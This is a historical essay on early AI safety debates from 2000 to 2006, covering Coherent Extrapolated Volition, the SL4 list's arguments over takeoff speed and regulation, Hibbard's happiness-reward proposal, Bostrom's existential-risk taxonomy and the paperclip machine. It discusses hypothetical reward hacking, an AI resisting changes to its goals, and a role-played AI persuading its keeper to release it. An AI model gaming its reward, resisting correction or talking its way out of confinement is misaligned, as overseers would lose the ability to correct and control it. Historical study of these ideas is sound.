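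Yudkowsky probably changed his mind twice. By June 2001 he had accepted that people must choose the starting point for an AI's values. By the end of 2002, if his memory of the date is right, he had also accepted that this was so difficult, and failure so likely to be fatal, that he should not go ahead until he positively knew it was safe. Only the second change amounts to "safely or not at all", and it committed only him and his small institute.

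Yudkowsky stopped believing that intelligence would make a superintelligence ethical, which had been his reason for putting the Singularity before humanity. He later declared everything he had written in or before 2002 completely obsolete, including his plans for seed AI and the 2001 study. But he still expected machines to improve themselves very quickly, and he still hoped to build one.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

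The AI in the 2001 study would begin by respecting people's volition, or will. It would not hurt, kill or change anyone against their wishes, and would try to do what they asked. For its lasting values, Yudkowsky wanted to rely on what nearly all human beings have in common, so that the programmers' opinions would not matter. He imagined combining everyone's wishes. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each centres on a different person, while altruistic wishes would add up. A majority would settle the most basic questions of fairness.

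*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, May 2004) updated "that part of Friendly AI theory that describes Friendliness". Its main new idea was to distinguish what people decide from what they want. An encyclopedia entry of the same name on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, retells his example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A, because Fred's decision was for box A but his volition was for box B.

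Yudkowsky proposed to find out humanity's volition in roughly the same way. In what he called poetic terms, it is what people would wish for under a list of conditions. A city that must decide whether to widen a crowded road can illustrate each of them:

| Condition | What it would mean for the city |
|---|---|
| "if we knew more" | Residents who want the wider road learn that it would fill up again within five years. |
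| "thought faster" | They have time to think the problem through, and may notice that staggered school hours would do as well. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | A driver who hates cyclists, and wishes she did not, counts as the person she would like to be. |
| "had grown up farther together" | Drivers and cyclists have spent years living with one another's arguments. |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | The AI relies on a wish only if different ways of working it out give much the same answer. |
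| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | It acts on what residents broadly share, such as fewer deaths, and not on each one's wish to send the traffic down another street. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The residents' wishes also govern the method. If they would not want an AI to count opinions that only a brilliant salesman could give them, it leaves those out. |

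To carry this out, the AI would need a detailed model of each person's mind. According to LessWrong's summary, it would predict what idealised versions of people would want, repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, and keep the desires that converge. Yudkowsky wanted it to record how reliable each prediction was. He called it "spread" if the AI could not tell whether Fred would want the wider road, and "muddle" if Fred would complain whether or not he got it. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

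The procedure would consider the wishes of all living people, giving the programmers no more weight than anyone else. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic" because it was only a starting point. According to LessWrong, its output would be used to generate the AI's utility function, the rule by which the AI scores possible outcomes. If people who knew more would prefer a quite different arrangement, the procedure could replace itself with that one.

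Yudkowsky described all this as an objective, a "thing-we're-trying-to-do", not a design. He did not know how to get from a model of Fred's brain to Fred's volition. He also did not know how to make a machine that rewrites itself keep to any chosen aim, and until somebody solved that problem, the programmers' choice of aim made no difference. He warned readers that arguing about the aim was easy and enjoyable, and would distract them from the technical work. He did not consider the aim final either, and joked that the paper should stay up to date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that the insight had taken two days.

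### Objections and his answers

Calling the proposal an aim answers the complaint that nobody can build it, but the aim itself may be unclear, because there may be no single fact about what Fred would want if he knew more. If he hears the case for trams before he hears the cost, he may become an enthusiast, and if he hears the cost first, he may never listen to the rest. Yudkowsky's answer was the idea of spread, which is that the AI should not act on any of Fred's possible wishes when reasonable ways of extrapolating lead to different ones. This makes the procedure safer, but it will do very little if most wishes depend on accidents like the order in which people hear the arguments.

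People might also disagree no matter how much they knew. In 2001 Yudkowsky had asked for a simple majority, but he now suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. These precautions are sensible, but a programmer would have to decide how much strength and clarity count for, and programmers' opinions were not supposed to matter.

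The definition offers some protection against humanity agreeing on something cruel, since it is based on what people would want if they were who they wished to be, and few people wish they were crueller. As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it, but not change it. A veto would stop an obvious horror, but it would be less useful if the outcome were very distant from anything people now understand, because a good result might then frighten the judge as much as a bad one.

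Yudkowsky objected to avoiding these puzzles by having decent programmers write down decent values, because their list would leave no room for moral growth. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built an AI on their best moral opinions, it might still be enforcing slavery. He also thought that if programmers could write their own values into a superintelligence, everyone else would have a reason to fight them for control of it. People would have less to fight over if the AI followed a procedure that gave the same answer whoever ran it, provided they believed that it did.

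The calculation does not include animals. Yudkowsky replied that if people who knew more would want animals to count, they would count in the result. That leaves both animals and people not yet born dependent on human goodwill.

The proposal can also look paternalistic, because an all-powerful AI might give Fred a tram when he has asked for a road. Yudkowsky had worried about this since 2001, when he quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a society that never intervenes without consent, even to help a citizen who has gone mad. Egan describes the consequence of that freedom as "an inalienable right to madness and suffering". Yudkowsky asked in marginal notes whether the citizen had not seen the madness coming, and why he had not authorised help in advance. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed self-reliance among the things people treasure, which their volition would therefore include.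 An AI that worked out what Fred wanted might find that he would rather make his own mistakes, and let him have the road.

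## What the SL4 list argued about, 2000–2006

Yudkowsky started the SL4 mailing list around 2000 for people who already took superintelligence seriously. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how much technological change a person can contemplate calmly. Someone at level 0 is comfortable with existing technology. Level 1 adds virtual reality and living to a hundred, level 2 the end of ageing and travel between planets, and level 3 nanotechnology, uploading and machines as intelligent as people. Level 4 is the Singularity. According to *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, readers have probably found their level if the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones "flaky".

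The shock level scale measures comfort with an idea rather than belief in it. In a comment on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post about the scale, a former Singularitarian was happy to discuss the wildest scenario without expecting it to happen. The commenter also pointed out that people at level 4 naturally see any step towards that level as a step towards the truth. A list that chose its members by shock level was therefore likely to attract people who agreed with one another.

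The Extropians list had other offshoots before SL4. In *Singularity mailing list*, a 1998 exchange, subscribers advertised one list on how to achieve superintelligence and another on how to survive the Singularity. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list followed in 1999. SL4 had stricter rules than the Extropians list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one. He wanted members to discuss advanced topics without repeating the basics, and moderators could step in.

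Many people belonged to several of these circles. The Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat in February 2002, and many of the same people visited the Extropians' chat room, according to SL4's chat page. By 2006 members were copying a single argument to SL4, the Extropians' newer list, the WTA's list and a list on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Goertzel recalls starting his AGI list in 2004, although messages from May 2003 carry an AGI list's address.

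### How fast a machine would rise

In 2000, Ben Goertzel was building an AI at a company called Webmind. In *'friendly AI' research* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message to the Extropians list on 24 October, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel expected AI to pass human intelligence slowly and still work within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

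The fallback argument works even if a hard takeoff is improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of one is 10 per cent and that designing for it adds two years to the work. The programmers will have wasted two years if the takeoff is slow, but if it is fast and they have not designed for it, they get no second attempt and everyone may die. Removing even part of that risk is worth a two-year delay.

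Precautions may do more harm than the delay itself, because a project that takes two years longer may lose to one that took none. Designing for a fast rise in machine intelligence also does little about the dangers of a slow one, in which many companies and governments would own powerful machines and might use them against one another or the public.

The argument came up again in May 2003, after Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the Singularity Institute's plans. On 14 May, Durant Schoon, a list member who sided with Yudkowsky, argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that, in the worst case, people would have no control over an AI's rapid ascent and no regulation could help once it began (Schoon, 2003). The machine would have to preserve its own morality while it rebuilt its mind. Schoon agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody should try to build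 a mind without a way to ensure this. Goertzel and another AI developer, Peter Voss, disagreed. Schoon wrote that the list had argued exhaustively about when to work on Friendliness, not whether to.

On 23 May Goertzel wrote that the key division was between people who expected a hard takeoff, triggered by a radical insight in AI design, and people who expected gradual progress, which would leave time for regulation and peer review. He now predicted a "semi-hard takeoff", and added that this "doesn't really bring much reassurance". If Yudkowsky had described Goertzel's earlier opinion correctly, Goertzel had moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's view.

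Hibbard (2003) replied in the same thread on 26 May that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and the Singularity years or decades after that. He said no current research was making real progress on what he called the grounding problem. He argued that a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it can connect the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of one. In his view, even an intelligent machine would need long experience to become wise, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

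The comparison with animals is weak because every child has to learn from the beginning, whereas engineers can copy a trained machine and let many copies gather experience at once. But some experience takes time however fast the learner thinks. A machine studying how a school reform affects children's adult lives has to wait for them to grow up.

The speed of takeoff mattered so much because it determined which problems members thought they had to solve. Yudkowsky (2003) had told Hibbard on 10 May that he was concerned with AIs "that go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. He did not worry about programs that belonged to powerful organisations but could not rapidly improve themselves, and he might dismiss disputes about them as "ordinary politics". Hibbard thought the organisations that owned such programs were the main danger.

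The list never settled the question. Yudkowsky debated it with Hanson in 2008 and later with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual rise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow rise would give people time to test AIs slightly less able than themselves and to involve governments, though the results might still be muddled and hard to control. People who disagreed still worked together. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book that Goertzel was co-editing. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, agreed that AGI would transform the world, but they left the speed open by adding "after a slow or hard takeoff".

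### Teaching a machine to value happiness

Hibbard proposed to make machines safe through reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries various actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that bring more of it. In "Super-intelligent Machines", an article of 2001, he wanted the reward to be human happiness:

1. Train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
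2. Build the result into a more intelligent machine as its innate emotion, so that it gains reward when people are happy and loses it when they are unhappy.
3. Let that machine learn to predict future human happiness, and use the predictions to guide what it does.

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard set this approach against Yudkowsky's Friendly AI design. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He also argued that a Friendly AI could work out what Friendliness meant only once it was superintelligent, and that until then whoever built it would choose what it learned to value. Yudkowsky replied the next day that the design was "confessedly incomplete", and agreed that the lack of a full specification was alarming.

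Hibbard could at least say what his machine should measure. On 11 May, Hibbard (2003) compared the machine's development to that of a baby, who begins by valuing warmth, milk and smiles and ends up loving its mother. Schoon asked why this would happen in a machine, and why it would happen in the right way. This was a good question because babies are born with brains that evolved to turn warmth and milk into attachment, and Hibbard had not explained what would do this in a computer.

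Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could get its reward by drugging people or by replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to do this or calculated that it would lose the fight. In 2001 he had counted on harmless mistakes in the laboratory to warn the programmers, but this mistake would give no warning.

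Hibbard (2003) answered the following day that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, connecting happiness with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's example weakens his own case. He would refuse the tape because he cares about his wife, and the sound pleases him as a sign that she is happy. A machine that valued the sound for its own sake would have no reason to refuse. Hibbard's better reply was that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any value defined by something a machine can sense. Stating the values in words like "good" does not avoid the difficulty, since somebody must eventually connect those words to something in the world.

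The quarrel resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was co-editing. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He also told a story about a neural network that US Army researchers trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days, and the network learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks. The story may be untrue, as Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report of it.

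In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that he had never proposed to use networks like the army's. He also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, describes this objection as the majority opinion among laypeople.

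Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied on 12 June that telling two pictures apart is easy, because all the necessary information is in the pictures. Deciding which of them counts as happiness requires a rule, and the rule is not in the pictures. In his example an AI learns from 15 items: three smiles that its teachers approve and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars that they do not. At least two rules fit all 15, but they give different answers when the AI has grown powerful and meets something new:

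| What the AI sees | Rule the teachers meant: a smiling person | Rule the AI may have learned: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 smiling people, in training | Approve | Approve |
| 12 animals and vehicles, in training | Reject | Reject |
| 2 smiling people, later | Approve | Approve |
| 3 tiny smiley faces, later | Reject | Approve |

Greater intelligence does not help if the AI has learned the wrong rule. It would know that the smiley faces were not people and would make more of them anyway. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore logically consistent, though he had not shown that a real system would learn the wrong rule.

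By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded when people agreed with it, and the other would learn how to make them happy. On 15 June 2006 he argued that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do (Hibbard 2006). Yudkowsky had already asked what would stop that machine from making tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!", a kind of failure AI researchers now call reward hacking. Continued learning lets people correct the mistakes they notice, provided that the machine still depends on real people for its reward.

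Yudkowsky kept the passage in his chapter and added a footnote directing readers to Hibbard's response. In September 2012, Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that he had made a different mistake, because his machine would have increased its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He said this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot. But the two failures are closely related, since in both the machine finds an easier way to earn its reward than improving people's lives. In May 2003, when he mentioned drugs, Yudkowsky had already raised the failure that Hibbard later conceded.

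### Relinquishment, regulation and the Proactionary Principle

Hibbard cared more about politics than about the details of his design. The best-known political proposal at the time came from Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy took the predictions of people like Moravec and Drexler seriously and was horrified by them. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

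Joy was the kind of alarmed believer Hanson had looked for in 1998, but few people on SL4 wanted to follow Joy. Hibbard thought prohibiting AI was technically impossible, and noted that Joy was pessimistic about a ban because people would want AI's benefits.

Max More took nearly the opposite position from Joy in his Proactionary Principle of 2004. He was responding to the precautionary principle, which in its strict forms forbids a new technology until its backers have shown it to be safe. He put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He argued that they should judge risks by scientific evidence rather than public alarm, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

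That rule could justify either speeding up or delaying superintelligence. Yudkowsky had hoped that a superintelligence would end death, saving about 55 million lives a year. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 6.4 billion people alive in 2004 amounts to 64 million expected deaths. On these figures, even a follower of More should accept a one-year delay that removed the risk, but not a two-year delay. The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, and the principle offers no way to estimate the risk of a technology that does not yet exist.

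Hibbard wanted to allow AI and regulate it. By his account, the Singularity Institute and most SL4 members wanted no regulation. He expected wealthy organisations to build the most powerful machines and give them the organisations' own values, which meant profit for companies and military power for governments. He thought only a broad public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them protect everyone else. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at "close to 1.0" but gave no derivation.

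Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that few people want to destroy the world, so the danger was that someone would do it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, while those who did not know how were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

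This answer assumes that people who understand the problem will use their understanding well. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering Friendly AI would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. Although he no longer believed that intelligence makes a machine good, he still believed something similar about programmers.

On 26 May he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet met the challenge. Three days later Hibbard (2003) posted a draft regulation requiring any machine that could learn, and could perform at least *N* operations a second, to have human happiness as its only initial value. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he gave as an example.

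To enforce the rule, manufacturers would build a control into every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*. The chip would stop working in a large cluster unless the owner had an inspection certificate. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build machines above the limit. In a milder version, the government would license other projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Treaties would cover other countries, with international inspectors like those for nuclear energy.

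Hibbard admitted that he had no experience in politics or law enforcement, and that a sufficiently efficient program could reach human-level intelligence below the limit. Faster hardware would also make the limit harder to maintain. If chips double in speed every 18 months, an ordinary chip becomes about a thousand times as fast in 15 years, so regulators would have to either raise the limit or inspect more and more ordinary computers.

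Yudkowsky replied that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's own design, which he called "invariably fatal". If he was right, the draft would have required every large project to use a fatal design. This is a serious objection to the clause about happiness, but the licences, inspectors and chip controls do not depend on that clause, and Yudkowsky did not address them in the reply that Hibbard quoted.

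Yudkowsky also wrote that democracy did not confer infallibility, and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people, and compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. The comparison was harsh, since Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would represent the whole species, but the public would have had no say in whether anyone built it. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard called Yudkowsky's newer proposal an improvement because it no longer relied on the undefined words, but complained that it still discounted politics before the Singularity.

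### Arguing without referees

Ideas met strong objections on SL4 within days. Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's first critique in detail the next day, and in three days Hibbard turned a general call for regulation into a draft that others could criticize. Both men were discussing how a powerful machine might exploit its reward before any such machine existed. An academic journal would have been slower and might well have rejected the subject as science fiction.

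On the other hand, nobody made Hibbard and Yudkowsky agree on their terms. A referee would probably have asked for a definition of "reinforcement learning" in the first round. Hibbard used the term for any process that keeps what succeeds, including evolution and the scientific method, while Yudkowsky was criticising the training methods that researchers actually used. Each could go on believing that the other had missed the point, and in 2006 Yudkowsky ended his side of the exchange by saying that he needed to move on.

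List members also ran no experiments on the point in dispute. Neural networks that classified pictures already existed, and a member could have trained one on ambiguous pictures to find out which rule it learned. The closest they came to an experiment was a wager in 2002 on whether a person could keep an AI confined. Yudkowsky played the AI in a typed conversation and persuaded the other player to release it.

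Factual errors could also persist. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that he had picked him out for criticism because Hibbard's proposal had appeared in a "peer-reviewed AI journal". He thought it unfair to hold people to the same standard for emails they had written in half an hour. But the article appeared in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard calls it a column in which he described his solution informally. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about the journal's subject and probably about the peer review, which he mentioned again in a later essay, *Magical Categories*.

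Yudkowsky could be hasty with outsiders as well. In his October 2000 message, he reported that Minsky had imagined an AI killing everyone to stop them from interfering while it worked on the Goldbach Conjecture, a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky took this for a beginner's version of an old idea and dismissed Minsky. But in the version Yudkowsky usually heard, the AI kills people to use their matter for computers. Minsky's AI kills them to avoid being interrupted, a motive that applies even to an AI that needs no more computers.

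Some useful work on SL4 had little to do with these quarrels. Wei Dai, one of the Extropians who had worked on digital money, exchanged messages there with Yudkowsky about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Dai's work led to what he later called updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent using this theory follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Dai had developed his ideas across several lists, including his own everything-list, a list about theories in which all possible universes exist. Dai (2010) noted in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he had cited three authors in that list's charter, and that two of them, Bostrom and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, had effectively become Singularitarians. The third, the physicist Max Tegmark, had just joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board.

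Because Dai's messages were scattered, later readers had trouble finding them. Good messages were also hard to find on SL4, where members could not vote them up or gather them into a standard account. Old members remembered the list as repetitive, despite its rule against rehashing basics. By 2008 it carried notices such as the Singularity Institute's *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, and discussion had begun to move to blogs. In March 2011 a subscriber who counted about a thousand times as much activity on LessWrong as on SL4 proposed formally closing the list. The few people who answered were divided, and the subscriber left after a month in which almost nothing but spam had arrived.

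## Bostrom's definition of existential risk, 2001–2003

In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. Writers in and around the transhumanist movement had already described many dangers one at a time. Drexler had written about runaway replicators, Joy about technologies that small groups could turn into weapons, and Yudkowsky about machines with bad goals. Bostrom put these dangers into one category based on how much they would destroy. He expanded the talk into a paper and invited comments on it in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The WTA's journal published the paper in March 2002, when he was at Yale.

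### Scope and intensity

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is how many people the risk threatens, and intensity is how badly it would affect each of them. A risk is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if they die or suffer permanent harm that ruins the life they hoped to live. He combined scope and intensity in a grid:

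| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past, including both world wars and AIDS, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also called such events tragic for the people they struck, but under his definition a disaster that kills tens of millions is existential only if it changes the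 long-term fate of the species.

Bostrom meant subjective probability, the best estimate people can make with what they know. Some builders of the first atomic bomb worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they could not be sure, so Bostrom counted the test as the first existential risk that people had created.

### Four ways to fail

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, for example because a terrorist releases self-copying nanobots that eat the biosphere. In a crunch, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with much longer lives and far stronger minds. A world government that permanently stopped technological progress would cause a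 crunch.

In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. For instance, the first uploaded mind might make itself superhumanly intelligent and then stop anyone else from following. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value. Bostrom's main example extends Hanson's economics of uploads. Minds that spend time on play have less time to work and copy themselves, so minds that only work may replace them. Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

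A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth on Bostrom's list of bangs, which he ordered roughly by probability and offered mainly as a basis for discussion. It follows the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people may unknowingly be living, and comes just before engineered viruses. His example, for which he refers readers to Yudkowsky, is a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device because its programmers wrongly made a calculation its supergoal. In a message of March 2000, Yudkowsky had written that even simple planning programs could avoid the mistake of letting a subgoal interfere with a supergoal. Bostrom's example is a different failure, because the machine plans well but its programmers gave it the wrong supergoal.

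Bostrom also lists superintelligence among the shrieks, either because its goals are faulty or because a small group has chosen them for its own benefit. But he thought an ordinary war between people and robots of roughly human ability, a common theme in the media, was extremely unlikely.

Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no date and did not add up separate estimates for each danger. He relied partly on indirect arguments, such as the absence of visible aliens. If some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that colonises the stars is extremely improbable, that step may still lie ahead of humanity, though he admitted that it may equally lie in the past. The 25 per cent covers every way of falling permanently short of posthumanity,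 so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, or of extinction by AI in particular.

### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom argued that people cannot use trial and error to manage a danger if the first failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They have managed most other dangers this way, as when engineers study a crash and change the design, or doctors learn from an epidemic. To prevent a disaster that nobody would survive, societies would have to foresee it and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong, while relying on instincts and institutions that had developed through survivable disasters.

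Countries would also have weak incentives to pay. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people builds a defence against extinction, it bears the whole cost, but 95 per cent of the living people it protects are in other countries. Future generations would also benefit but cannot contribute.

The argument is weaker for dangers that follow smaller accidents of the same kind. Bostrom noted that minor meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he thought most serious risks had no such precedent. Whether small AI accidents would provide useful warnings depends on how fast AI improves, a question that members of SL4 could not settle.

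Bostrom thought that if a state refused to regulate a form of nanotechnology that would soon let almost anyone destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, other states should be ready to use force against it, even if it had attacked nobody. He limited this to cases where inaction would very probably lead to catastrophe, and to the least force that would work. But a government has only its own estimate of the danger. The bomb-builders' worry about the atmosphere was reasonable but wrong, and a state that went to war over a similar worry would kill people for nothing.

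### Maxipok and differential technological development

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one policy has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and leads to modest prosperity, while another has an 89 per cent chance and leads to great wealth. Maxipok favours the first, however large the difference in wealth.

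Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so every action has the same worst case. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near, which Bostrom joked meant that everyone should start partying.

Bostrom still doubted that bans would hold, and with self-copying nanobots a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, researchers would develop vaccines and sensors before new biological weapons, and defences against nanobots before the nanobots themselves.

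Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He thought that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence could help them build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both, and their chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance is 70 per cent. But if haste raises the risk from superintelligence to 50 per cent, their chance falls to 50 per cent, and waiting would be safer. The argument therefore depends on how much haste adds to the risk, which Bostrom did not estimate.

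### Unrealised potential

The word "potential" in the definition reflects a transhumanist assumption. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential disaster if ten billion healthy, free and contented people kept the technology of 2002 until the ageing sun made the Earth uninhabitable, because they would never become posthuman. Many people would call that outcome a success. Bostrom listed "technological arrest" as one kind of crunch, even if the only cause was that the technology needed to become posthuman proved too difficult to develop.

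Bostrom's definition gave him an answer to anyone who blamed technology for the new dangers. Without technology, he wrote, the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. But that claim follows from his definition, so it will not persuade someone who never wanted posthumanity. Moravec argued that some accident eventually destroys any culture that stands still, and his argument gives such a person a better reason to worry about stagnation.

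Bostrom also considered the idea that a good future should include as many of the people now alive as possible. On that assumption, even a smooth transition to posthumanity 80 years later would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died first. The 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky had cited as his reason for hurrying would then be part of an existential disaster already under way. Bostrom called this "a profound axiological problem", meaning one about what has value, and left it open. Another of his crunches was "dysgenic" pressures, in which less intelligent people have more children. He thought the process too slow to matter, but including it later drew charges of eugenics.

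People who reject transhumanism can still accept bangs as existential risks, since they can fear a doomsday virus without wanting a posthuman future. They have more reason to dispute the other three classes. Bostrom conceded that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) revised the classification, giving the classes plainer names but keeping permanent stagnation as one of them.

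### The paperclip machine

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) focused on superintelligence alone. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence might reason about ethics better than people do, but still held, as in 1998, that its designers would choose its motives. He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it could, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers mistakenly building such a machine, which turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

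The machine resists because, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, an AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness will keep that goal, just as someone who truly cares about you will not turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you.

Bostrom therefore advised builders to give the machine one explicit top goal. The argument may not apply to people, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal, and it would not apply to a machine built in a similar way. The advice is risky because a goal the programmers got wrong would be just as stable as a correct one. Bostrom suggested that they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant, or how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a long time to think. This helps only if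 the machine already has the goal of doing what people mean. Yudkowsky made a similar idea the basis of Coherent Extrapolated Volition a year later.

Bostrom had defended this separation of intelligence from goodness on the mailing lists. His example of an arbitrary goal in 1998 was park benches. Yudkowsky (1998) still trusted superintelligent minds to be ethical, and in a message of 6 December he quoted Bostrom as "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". In what is apparently the same exchange, Bostrom wanted to make sure that the machines would be kind to humans, and Yudkowsky replied that this would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death".

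The earliest known mention of paperclips is by Yudkowsky, who had come to share Bostrom's view by 2003. On 11 March that year, he told the Extropians list about a hostile AI with no human qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example. Bostrom presented his paper, which also used paperclips, at a conference in Germany that opened on 28 July. Speakers usually submit their papers months ahead, so the dates do not show who thought of the example first.

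By February 2004, members of the SL4 mailing list were using the paperclip example. Keith Henson suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for, move on to report covers, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson had assumed that the machine would care what people invented paperclips for.

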